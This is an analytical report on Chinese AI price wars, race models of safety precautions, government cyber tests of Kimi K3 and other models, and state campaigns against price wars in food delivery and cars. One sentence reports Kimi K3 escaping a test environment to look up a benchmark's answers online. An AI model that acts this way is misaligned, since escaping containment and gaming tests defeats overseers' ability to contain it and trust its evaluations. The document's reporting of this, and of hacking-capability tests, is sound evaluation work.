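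The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability rises to 0.7, A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%.

Zhang Junlin of Sina Weibo blamed the price war on AI models having become too similar. In the race model, similar capabilities also lead firms to take fewer precautions, even when neither firm changes its prices. Low prices and poor safety can therefore appear together without either causing the other.

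More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, where *e* is how much more it values its own safe win than a rival's. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

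By this reasoning, a price war that drove start-ups out of the market would make the race safer. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

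Chinese developers can gauge each other's progress because they publish test scores and sell access to their models, which rivals can try. Lin adds that the leading developers all work within a two-hour flight of each other and poach each other's researchers, who presumably bring some knowledge of their old employer's progress. In the race model, this knowledge raises the risk, which is always lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is.

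The model describes a single race with one winner, but commercial developers release AI models repeatedly and can fix some faults after release. Their customers also use many AI models at once, so the precautions of developers behind the leader matter too.

### Adding a price to the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not include prices in their model, but they can be added. Suppose a firm earns 10 if it wins, loses 10 in a disaster and gets nothing if a rival wins. The gap between winning and losing to a rival is 10, and the gap between winning and a disaster is 20, so *e*, the ratio of the two, is 0.5. If a price war halves the prize to 5, *e* falls to 5/15, or one-third. A leader whose lead is 0.1 would then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.3, because a smaller prize justifies less risk.

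The result reverses if firms believe the survivor of the price war will control the market and can raise prices later. With a prize of 30, *e* is 0.75 and the same leader lowers its safety level to about 0.13.

Thin margins seem unlikely to have directly reduced safety testing much in 2024 by leaving less money for it. Zhipu's loss on API sales was tiny compared with its research budget, so it could still have paid for tests of its GLM models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had other businesses to fund work on Qwen, Doubao and Ernie, and DeepSeek said it still earned a small margin on V2.

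Low prices have a stronger effect on how many people encounter a fault. Doubao's usage grew from 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to more than 4 trillion by December, and its low price may have been one reason. If an average request used 1,000 tokens and one request in a million produced dangerous advice, the daily number of dangerous answers would have grown from 120 to about 4,000. ByteDance would have had to cut the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of about 33 to keep the number constant.

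The faults can also do more damage as chatbots take on new tasks. In a February 2026 holiday promotion, Alibaba gave away milk tea to people who ordered it through Qwen, and the research firm QuestMobile counted more than 73.5 million users on a single day, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026). Doubao passed 144 million daily users over the same holiday. Qwen knew the location of customers who used Alibaba's payment app and could take a payment with one tap, so a mistake could cost them money. Use fell after the holiday, but a week-long offer can still expose tens of millions of people to a feature that few had tried before.

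Cheap inference also makes testing cheaper. Government researchers now run one hacking test ten times, allowing the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At Qwen-Long's input price, the maximum of one billion tokens would have cost 20,000 yuan before 21 May 2024 and 500 yuan afterwards. At the lower price, a developer can afford to run such a test on every version of its model.

Lower model prices save little on simpler tests. Generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost 20 yuan even at Qwen-Long's old output price. Most of the expense is paying the experts who write the questions and judge the answers, which a price war does not reduce.

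### Release dates

If the price war had hurried developers, the time between their releases should have shortened after May 2024. But that time depends heavily on which releases are counted. For example, the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K1.5 in January 2025 and Kimi K2 on 11 July, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026. If only these three models are counted, the gap between Moonshot's releases grew from about six months to just over a year.

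However, Moonshot also released K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code between K2 and K3. Counting those, a new model appeared every 74 days on average. K3.1 Pro came 99 days after K3, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same base model with much more training on top, which takes less time than building a new one. A short interval may therefore reflect less development work rather than less testing.

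All these releases came after the 2024 price war, so they cannot show whether it sped up Moonshot's releases. Moonshot released K1.5 within days of DeepSeek's R1, and K2 days after Baidu made Ernie 4.5 open source. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit a race to match rivals' models better than a reaction to token prices.

### Promises of care

On 21 May 2024, the day Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

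Zhipu made this promise ten days after cutting its prices, so it evidently thought it could compete on price and still make a public pledge. But signing carried little risk, because the commitments are voluntary and no authority can punish a company for breaking them. The same is true of the commitments that Chinese developers made through an industry body in December 2024.

Such a pledge restrains a developer when it leads the developer to hold back a model it would otherwise have released. To recognise such a case, outsiders need to know the threshold the company set and how the model performed against it. They cannot work out either from the research spending and API margins that Zhipu reports in its accounts.

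### Independent tests of Chinese models

Government researchers tested models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek for hacking ability in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it.

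The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes. K3 scored 32%, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

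The other test simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a well-guarded company would be a much harder target.

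These scores measure ability, so a low score does not mean that a developer was careful. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work, and a cautious developer would have trained it to refuse or added a filter. The public versions of the American models had such safeguards, but the institutes switched them off to measure the models' full ability, so the comparison does not show how well those safeguards work.

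AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. It chose them as candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The tests again measured the models' abilities, not the developers' procedures.

Low prices make weak safeguards more dangerous. If each attempt on the simulated network has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens for the earlier Kimi K2. At that rate, ten attempts using 100 million tokens each would cost $600, ignoring the higher price of output. A safeguard that blocked these attempts would matter more at this price than when the same tokens cost $20,000.

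### The training data that Moonshot removed

Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it released the model on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data to limit misuse of the open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model was available immediately in Moonshot's apps and API, but the company planned to publish the weights later, by 4 November.

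Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reviewed Moonshot's account of its cyber work. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that the model became better at hacking as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

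It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The models received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the program itself. They had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

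The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the additional training had raised the success rate by 57.2 percentage points since K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model is still far better at this kind of attack than the one whose safeguards failed to stop UK AISI and CAISI's tests in July.

Nobody outside Moonshot has checked these figures, and the test may be fairly easy. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which required it to run code of its choice on the target, but it never managed this in ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The two tests used different software and rules, so the results do not contradict each other, but the new model's 81% on Moonshot's test probably overstates what it could do against a modern browser.

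Moonshot's standard was relative to other models. It did not want open weights to push the limits of AI hacking abilities, and it said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model, but it would have beaten that model without the removal. Such a rule prevents a developer from being the first to release a dangerous ability, but it also lets every open model become more dangerous as closed models improve. If all developers followed it, the least careful company at the frontier would determine how dangerous the others' models could become.

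The removal also seems to have done Moonshot little competitive harm. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company gives up much less in the race when it can remove a dangerous skill without losing the one its customers pay for.

The Chinese state may have had some influence. A week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot could not have retrained a model of this size in a week, so the published draft cannot have caused the removal, although the company may have known the draft was coming. Moonshot also had reason to worry about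 its reputation abroad. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Price, rivalry and older habits

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro safer while prices were still falling. In May 2026 DeepSeek had made its 75% price cut on V4-Pro permanent, and Lin expected rivals to retaliate. So price competition does not always prevent a developer from taking more care, although Moonshot might have made the model safer still if it had faced less competition of any kind.

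Poor safety testing at Chinese developers after May 2024 could have three explanations. If the price cuts were responsible, testing should have declined most at the companies whose margins fell most, and 01.AI, which refused to cut its prices, should have maintained its testing. If developers were racing to match each other's capabilities, they would have hurried their releases whatever they charged. And if they had never tested much for dangerous abilities, the price war may have changed nothing.

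Before the steep price cuts began, Zhang reported that competition was pushing safety down Chinese companies' list of priorities. Developers were then competing mainly to build better models, which gives some support to the idea that rivalry over capabilities mattered. Zhipu's small loss on tokens also counts against price as the main cause.

Western developers have faced similar pressure. Kimi K2 cost less than a third as much as comparable OpenAI models, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. On 12 July 2025, the day after K2's release, OpenAI postponed its own open model indefinitely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more safety tests. The postponement counts against the idea that low prices force developers to hurry, but it lasted less than a month, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep working on its model after seeing a strong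 rival.

OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards is clearer evidence of restraint. After internal tests, the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Its preparedness framework, a set of rules first published in 2023, required the slowdown. OpenAI voluntarily told the American government about the delay.

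Moonshot also followed its own rule, but OpenAI's was more demanding. OpenAI based its release decision on what the model could do, while Moonshot looked at what other companies had already released. One possible reason, based on the race model, is that a developer with a lead can give up some of it for safety. By that reasoning, Chinese developers would take more precautions if one of them pulled clearly ahead of the others, and OpenAI would take fewer as they caught up with it.

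## Price wars the state tried to stop: food delivery and cars

On 30 July 2024, two months after the first wave of AI price cuts, the party's Politburo pledged to prevent "involutionary vicious competition". *How Tackle ‘Race to the Bottom’ Competition* (Yu, 2025) dates the official campaign against involution from this meeting. Carmakers were already in a price war and hoped the pledge would end it, Caixin's *Politburo Pledge to Curb ‘Vicious Competition’ Sparks Hope* (2024) reported the next day. But the same meeting endorsed weeding out unproductive companies to promote "survival of the fittest", according to ABC News' *China's top leaders vow to support consumers and improve confidence*. A price war weeds out companies quickly, so the two aims could conflict.

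### From a warning to a campaign

The leadership returned to the subject at its December 2024 economic conference, and the government's 2025 work report called for a "comprehensive rectification". On 1 July 2025 the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission told officials to use the law against disorderly low-price competition and to guide outdated capacity out of the market. That week two party publications, People's Daily and Qiushi, named solar power, new-energy vehicles, energy storage and e-commerce platforms among the offenders. Their list, as Yu reports it, does not include AI models. A month later, the economist Luo Zhiheng said in *Curbing cutthroat competition high on agenda* (Li, 2025) that the campaign had entered a phase of "substantive implementation".

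Falling prices and excess capacity explain much of the urgency. By June 2025 producer prices had been falling for 33 months, and in the first quarter of that year Chinese industry used only 74.1% of its capacity. Yu also cites a Goldman Sachs finding that China's capacity exceeded global demand in five of seven manufacturing sectors.

Spare capacity pushes prices below full cost because a company has already paid for its factory. Suppose a carmaker spends 100,000 yuan on parts and labour for each car, and the cost of the factory works out to another 30,000 yuan per car. If it sells a car for 110,000 yuan, it records a loss of 20,000 yuan, but it is still 10,000 yuan better off than if it had not built the car. Its rivals make the same calculation, so prices can stay below full cost for years.

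### The food delivery war of 2025

The online retailer JD.com launched a food delivery app in February 2025 to compete with Meituan, the market leader, and Alibaba's Ele.me. It waived merchants' registration fees for a year, promised to pay social security for full-time riders and subsidised customers, according to Zhang and Song on the economics site ProMarket. By 1 June JD.com was handling 25 million orders a day.

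SAMR and four other agencies called in all three companies in May and urged them to compete in a "fair and orderly" way. The largest escalation came afterward. In early July, Alibaba announced 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in subsidies over a year and gave out Saturday coupons worth up to 188 yuan per user. Meituan had its own "100 billion yuan subsidy" plan, according to CGTN's *Top market regulator urges food delivery platforms to compete rationally* (2025), and responded with more giveaways. Its daily orders passed 120 million on the first weekend of July and reached 150 million a week later. The free offers reportedly crashed systems and delayed deliveries. These figures come from Bao and Han (2025), *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War*.

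Restaurants paid for part of the discounts. The Dalian Food Industry Association complained of a "systemic crisis" because the platforms were forcing merchants to absorb the cost. For example, a restaurant that earns 5 yuan on a 30-yuan meal would lose 1 yuan per order if the platform cut the price by 12 yuan and made the restaurant fund half of that. The restaurant could refuse, but its customers may then order from a competitor.

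On 18 July SAMR summoned the companies again and told them to correct irregular promotions. Two weeks later Meituan, JD.com, Taobao and Ele.me publicly pledged to plan their subsidies better and avoid selling "significantly below cost" (Cheng, 2025, *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting*). The word "significantly" still allowed them to sell at a smaller loss. On 9 September SAMR's spokesperson was still warning the platforms about unfair competition, and Caixin's *China’s Regulator Ramps Up Push to Curb Food Delivery Subsidy War* (2025) described the subsidy war as intensifying.

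Zhang and Song put the three platforms' combined spending at more than 100 billion yuan in two quarters of 2025. Inside Retail's *Inside China’s food delivery price war and why regulators are intervening* gives the same sum for consumer subsidies over the whole year. That sum was almost 19 times the size of the Chinese market for large language models in 2024.

Officials took a stronger measure on 9 January 2026, when the State Council's antitrust office opened an inquiry into the whole food delivery market. The office said price wars, heavy subsidies and manipulation of online traffic were distorting the market and squeezing the real economy (Cheng 2026, *China launches antitrust review of food delivery sector*). GDN Online's *China to probe food delivery platforms* also linked the inquiry to deflation, since consumer prices were the same at the end of 2025 as at the start.

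Inside Retail reported that subsidies were easing by then. The inquiry had only just begun, so it cannot have caused much of that decline. The earlier talks may have helped, but Meituan had also reported its first quarterly loss since late 2022 and Alibaba's profits had fallen, so both companies had good commercial reasons to spend less.

Regulators evidently still saw a problem in June 2026, when SAMR published draft rules on delivery subsidies that would stop platforms from making merchants join promotions or pay for them (AsiaOne, 2026, *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy*). The rules would also require platforms to disclose data on their subsidies (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on 'irrational' food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*).

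In April 2026 SAMR took 3.6 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income from seven food delivery platforms for failing to check food vendors' licences properly, rather than for the price war, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese regulator fines, confiscates $671m from food delivery platforms*. In September its officials opened cases against units of Meituan and Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026). The Alibaba unit sells air travel, so that case at least is unlikely to concern delivery subsidies.

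### Why a talk often fails

A company has little reason to cut subsidies after a regulatory talk if cutting them would cost it more than any penalty. Suppose two platforms each spend 100 million yuan a day on subsidies. A platform that stops alone saves 100 million but loses customers worth 150 million. If its rival stops, the platform still gains by continuing, because it wins customers worth 150 million for the 100 million it spends. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither will stop unless it expects penalties of at least 50 million a day for continuing.

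Regulators could not impose a penalty that large under the Pricing Law, which caps fines at 1 million yuan for a company with no illegal gains. That is the value of about 5,300 of Alibaba's largest coupon packages.

Caixin's *China’s Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025) argues that large subsidies are rational, even necessary, for a delivery platform that wants to dominate. More customers attract more restaurants, which attract still more customers, and the platform can later recover its subsidies from the merchants. The commentary recommends making it easier for merchants, riders and customers to use several apps, which would reduce the reward for winning.

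The Anti-Monopoly Law is a bigger threat to companies, with fines of 1 to 10% of annual sales, and it fitted food delivery much better than AI. In the last quarter of 2025, Meituan had 48% of the market, Alibaba 33% and JD.com 19%, according to the research firm iResearch. The law presumes that two companies are jointly dominant if together they have two-thirds of a market, and Meituan and Alibaba had 81%. They could try to rebut that presumption, and Zhang and Song conclude from the same shares that nobody dominates any more. No pair of AI developers with known shares in 2024 came close to the two-thirds threshold.

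### Carmakers and the warning of January 2026

Officials were slower to confront the car industry, even though its price war had started earlier. BAIC and Mercedes-Benz represented the industry at SAMR's February 2025 talks on price wars. Trivium China pointed out that the companies driving the price cuts, such as BYD and Tesla, did not attend. More than 60 car models became cheaper in early 2025.

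The price war also hurt suppliers. CCPIT, China's official trade promotion council, reported that the car industry's net margin fell to 4.3% in 2024 and that large manufacturers passed the pressure on by paying suppliers late or demanding last-minute price cuts. Parts makers' liabilities grew by 10.6% that year. In June 2025, 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. This eased the problem of late payments, but the industry was still adding capacity, as investment in car manufacturing had grown by 23.4% in the first five months of the year.

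On 14 January 2026, MIIT, the NDRC and SAMR summoned the main new-energy vehicle makers to a closed meeting. The agencies demanded an end to excessive competition, promised tighter cost investigations and price supervision, and threatened "severe penalties". The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026) reported that nearly all of the ten largest carmakers were nevertheless running promotions by mid-month.

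This is weak evidence that carmakers defied the warning. BMW had cut the prices of more than 30 models in early January, before the meeting, and other companies had probably planned their new-year offers before it too. A few days is also too short a time to judge whether the warning worked. Better evidence came in June 2026, when MIIT and SAMR summoned carmakers again and told them to stop selling below cost, which they would probably not have needed to do if the January meeting had succeeded.

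Carmakers also found ways to cut prices without changing list prices. BYD improved several hybrids and charged the same for them, and Tesla offered interest-free loans of up to five years. A five-year interest-free loan of 200,000 yuan is worth about 19,000 yuan, almost a tenth of the amount borrowed, to a buyer who would otherwise pay 4% interest. A regulator who polices list prices would miss both offers. AI developers can do this even more easily, by giving away tokens or offering a better model at the same price.

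| Price war | Harm that officials or state bodies named | Tools | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivery, 2025 | Squeezed businesses, distorted competition, pressure on the real economy | Talks in May and July, public pledges, then an antitrust inquiry in January 2026 | Subsidies grew after the first talk and eased by January 2026, partly because of losses |
| Cars, January 2026 | Excessive competition, thin margins, pressure on suppliers | Talk by three agencies, threat of cost investigations and severe penalties | Promotions were widespread in mid-January, and officials repeated the demand in June |

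### The new rules and a company's own model

Lawmakers revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025, and the new version took effect on 15 October. Article 14 bars platforms from making merchants sell below cost under the platform's pricing rules. Article 15 bars large companies from using their strength to impose unreasonable terms or late payment on small ones. Platforms must also set up ways to report and settle disputes over unfair competition, according to the Shanghai government's *Lawmakers adopt revised law on fair market practices* (2025).

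The revised law, as Zhang and Song and Gibson Dunn describe it, targets only below-cost sales that a platform compels. Zhang and Song think the legislators saw heavy subsidies as a disguised form of compulsion, but even on that broad reading, Article 14 requires a merchant whom the platform has pushed into selling at a loss. Baidu did not push any merchant to do so when it made its own models free. The article might apply if a cloud company sold other developers' models through a marketplace and made those developers join its price cuts.

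The NDRC and SAMR added measures against disorderly pricing on 9 October 2025, mainly cost investigations and closer supervision of prices. According to Bloomberg Government, the agencies warned that below-cost bidding and price wars could let "bad money" drive out good. Officials could use a cost investigation to find out what an AI developer spends on inference, but they would still need a law that forbids the price it charges.

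Rules on platform pricing came into force on 10 April 2026 and will last five years. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, they ban platform operators and the businesses that sell through them from selling below cost to exclude competitors. The rules might apply to a model offered on a cloud marketplace, but it is less clear that a developer that simply sells access to its own model counts as a platform operator.

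*Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (Cheng, 2025) cites experts who read the Pricing Law's existing ban on dumping as covering only goods and only sellers, so an AI company could plausibly have argued in 2024 that the ban did not apply to it. A draft amendment, which the NDRC and SAMR published on 24 July 2025, would settle that doubt. Its new Article 14 would extend the ban to services and to companies that force others to sell below cost (Changhao, 2025, *Translation*).

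Officials would still have to show that a developer wanted to squeeze out rivals or monopolise the market. The draft also allows lower service prices for "legitimate reasons", and a fall in inference costs would surely be one. DeepSeek could have relied on that exception in May 2024 if its account of its costs was true. Baidu would have found it harder to justify a price of zero.

The State Council approved the amendment in principle on 16 October 2026 and sent it to the legislature, Yicai reported. It was still a draft on 11 November, when the state-owned Economic Daily set out how officials should apply it in *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (2026). The newspaper called price cuts from technical progress or efficiency a sign of a lively market, and said only companies that ignore costs to drive out competitors should be punished.

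| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Could it reach a company that cuts the price of its own model? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law | In force since October 2025 | No, unless the company also forces others to sell below cost |
| NDRC and SAMR measures | Announced in October 2025 | They could expose its costs, but another law would have to forbid the price |
| Platform pricing rules | In force since April 2026 | Possibly, if it sells the model through a platform |
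| Pricing Law amendment | Draft | Yes, if officials prove a below-cost price and the intent to drive out rivals |

Whether a model is sold below cost would depend largely on how officials count costs. In September 2026 SAMR said it would write separate rules on dumping and guide trade associations in setting standards for calculating costs, according to National Business Daily's *市场监管总局：“十五五”时期加快修订价格法 严打恶意低价竞争* (2026). Suppose a developer spends 100 million yuan training a model that processes 100 trillion tokens. Training then adds 1 yuan to the cost of every million tokens. If inference costs another 0.6 yuan per million tokens and the developer charges 1 yuan, the price covers inference but falls below the total cost of 1.6 yuan.

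The developer could also argue that its low price will bring in ten times as many tokens, which would reduce the training cost to 0.1 yuan per million tokens. The total cost would then be 0.7 yuan, making the same price profitable. An official can check how much a company has spent, but not how much its model will be used.

### Were AI companies spared because they did less harm?

The AI price cuts of 2024 hurt fewer people than the price wars in food delivery and cars. Rival developers and their investors bore the losses, while the customers, mostly businesses, paid less. No AI company made restaurants fund its discounts, as delivery platforms did, or delayed payments to parts makers, as carmakers did. Kai-Fu Lee kept 01.AI's price high, but a restaurant that depended on Meituan could not really stay out of the discounting.

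The AI market was also too small for any official worried about deflation to gain much by raising token prices. Producer prices had already been falling since autumn 2022 when DeepSeek released V2. But customers spent only 5.3 billion yuan on large language models in 2024, and about 300 times as much, 1.64 trillion yuan, on food delivery.

Demand also grew much faster for large models than for cars. A carmaker that cuts its prices by 10% has to sell 11% more cars to keep its revenue, but China's car industry association expected total sales to grow by only 1% in 2026, so companies had to take most of their extra sales from each other. Alibaba needed to sell 40 times as many input tokens to make up for its price cut on Qwen-Long, but ByteDance's token use grew about 33-fold between May and December 2024. In a market growing that fast, low prices can bring in new customers rather than only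 shift existing ones between companies.

The contrast is less clear than this suggests. China's AI computing centres were mostly idle in 2024, so AI had excess capacity too, although cheap models could increase use of the centres. Start-ups came under pressure, and the industry ministry's think tank saw the danger to them. Trivium China judged that cut-throat competition had sharply reduced the return on research in the technology, solar and car industries, and officials could have worried about the same effect in AI.

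Officials also judge harm by what they want from an industry. According to Zhang and Song, Beijing supported price competition between online platforms for a decade because it brought cheap goods and work for people on low incomes, then changed its mind when it began to value innovation more. If the government wanted businesses to adopt AI, officials were likely to see cheap tokens first as a benefit.

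However, the state can still intervene when companies in an industry it favours cut prices. It gave buyers of new-energy vehicles a tax break and still summoned the makers. The car price war was already "protracted" in July 2024, almost 18 months before the meeting at which the state threatened severe penalties, so its eight months of silence on AI were unremarkable.

SAMR therefore probably did not act in 2024 more because there were no merchants, workers or suppliers with complaints than because officials favoured AI. That favour better explains why public bodies subsidised AI use and state-linked publications welcomed lower prices. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because both gave officials reason to leave token prices alone. SAMR's summons over AI app giveaways in February 2026 allows a closer comparison, since those promotions looked much more like the delivery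 war.

SAMR's priorities since then fit this explanation. MLex's *China distinguishes legitimate discounting from 'malicious' low-price conduct* (2026) describes a commentary in a publication linked to the agency. The commentary listed livestream shopping, food delivery and key industrial products as the main targets. It objected to low prices that come with low quality rather than to low prices in general, and acknowledged that officials still had to work out when involution becomes illegal.

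Zhang and Song infer that Beijing hopes the campaign will lead companies to put the money they save into research, and Economic Daily likewise urges them to compete on innovation instead of price. Zhang and Song doubt that this will work, since companies protected from price competition may collude and keep the profit. But if it did work in AI, stopping a price war could speed up the race for capability, because developers would have more money and more reason to build stronger models quickly.

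## AI giveaways, price cuts and price rises in 2026

In the weeks before the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, the large technology companies paid people to try their AI. Baidu started in late January, Tencent on 1 February and Alibaba on 6 February. Alibaba used almost free milk tea to attract people to its Qwen app, linking the food delivery war to the competition between chatbots.

Their three pledges totaled 4.5 billion yuan, about 85% of what Chinese customers spent on large language models in 2024 but less than a tenth of the subsidies that Alibaba alone promised delivery customers in 2025. The table combines figures from Inside Retail and from Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). Most of the results are rough because they come from an AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page and originated with the companies themselves.

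| Company and app | Pledge (yuan) | What users got | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion | Milk tea for 0.01 yuan and other shopping offers | More than 130 million people used its shopping features |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion | Cash in digital "red envelopes", paid into WeChat wallets | 3.6 billion lucky draws |
| Baidu, Ernie | 500 million | Red envelopes worth up to 10,000 yuan | Monthly users quadrupled by 10 February |
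| ByteDance, Doubao | No sum given | Prizes such as robot dogs and smart speakers | 1.9 billion interactions on New Year's Eve |

Alibaba said it took more than 10 million orders in the first nine hours. Delivery riders crowded outside tea shops, and the company had to suspend its coupons because its systems were overloaded.

The companies were copying Tencent, which a decade earlier had used digital red envelopes to turn WeChat users into customers of its payment service. They also remembered the previous New Year, when DeepSeek's R1 model prompted a rush to try chatbots. By June 2025, China had 515 million generative AI users, 266 million more than six months earlier. A company that got these users into the habit of using its chatbot could hope to sell them food, travel and films through it.

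The companies cut API prices in 2024, but the chatbots in these campaigns were already free, so a company that wanted to make a better offer had to subsidise something else. If Alibaba spent its whole budget on the 130 million people who shopped through Qwen, it spent about 23 yuan on each. At the price it set for Qwen-Long in May 2024, that sum would have bought 46 million input tokens, far more than most people could use. The campaign therefore looked like a drinks promotion to a market regulator.

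### The summons of 13 February

SAMR called in seven platforms on 13 February: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (Alibaba's fast-delivery service). The regulator published a statement the next day. According to the paraphrase in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026), it told the companies to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, take responsibility for their own conduct, "further standardize promotional campaigns" and eliminate involution-style competition. Nothing in Cheng's account concerns AI.

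Other reports added a link between the summons and AI. The Russian site vc.ru, citing Bloomberg, described the summons as a demand to technology platforms "and AI companies", then discussed free chatbots and cheap API access. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) is inconsistent about the link. It presents the summons as a response to AI red envelopes in the heading, says the meeting "may have been related" to them in the text below, and treats the link as settled in the conclusion.

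The meeting was likely linked to the AI giveaways, since four of the seven companies were running them that week. But the list of companies suggests that SAMR had platform promotions in general in mind. It included JD.com and Meituan, which had fought Alibaba over food delivery, but not the leading independent AI developers, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, which therefore received no instruction. Bao (2026), in *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition*, counts the meeting as the third and broadest intervention within a year, after the two talks with the delivery companies, and also does not mention AI.

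On the same Friday, three agencies including SAMR summoned six travel platforms about the loans they offered customers. Regulators were evidently scrutinizing one platform business after another before the holiday. Alibaba's tea promotion was an obvious target because it used subsidies to increase orders in the delivery market, which the State Council's antitrust office had been examining since January.

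SAMR issued antitrust compliance guidelines on 14 February. They list eight areas of risk, including selling below cost, forcing merchants to choose one platform, treating customers unequally and colluding through algorithms. The Anti-Monopoly Law bans below-cost prices only for dominant companies, so the guidelines gave SAMR little help against a chatbot promotion in a market where at least four large companies were competing for users.

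The campaigns continued after the summons. Doubao's 1.9 billion interactions came three days later. Cinema ticket bookings through Qwen rose 372-fold on 15 and 16 February, according to Caixin Global's digest, and on 17 February Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions and add new services. By then Ant Group was offering cash to new users of its medical app, which ranked first among free iPhone apps in China, followed by Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen.

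"Defiance" is too strong a word for this, because SAMR had asked for orderly promotions, not an end to them, and Alibaba could extend an offer while improving its terms. The companies may also have trimmed sums they never published. Still, SAMR acted a week after the largest campaign had begun, and if it wanted less competition for chatbot users over the holiday, it achieved nothing visible.

### The price cuts of May and June

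Three months later, developers started another round of API price cuts. On 22 May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, lowering the price of a million output tokens from 24 yuan to 6. On 27 May, the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut some prices for its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% and dropped its surcharge for long inputs. *Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化* (雷, 2026) reports both cuts.

Xiaomi published an engineering explanation three days after its price cut. Part of the explanation was sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of recent tokens. The memory needed stops growing once a text is longer than the window, so Xiaomi can afford to charge a single price for long and short inputs.

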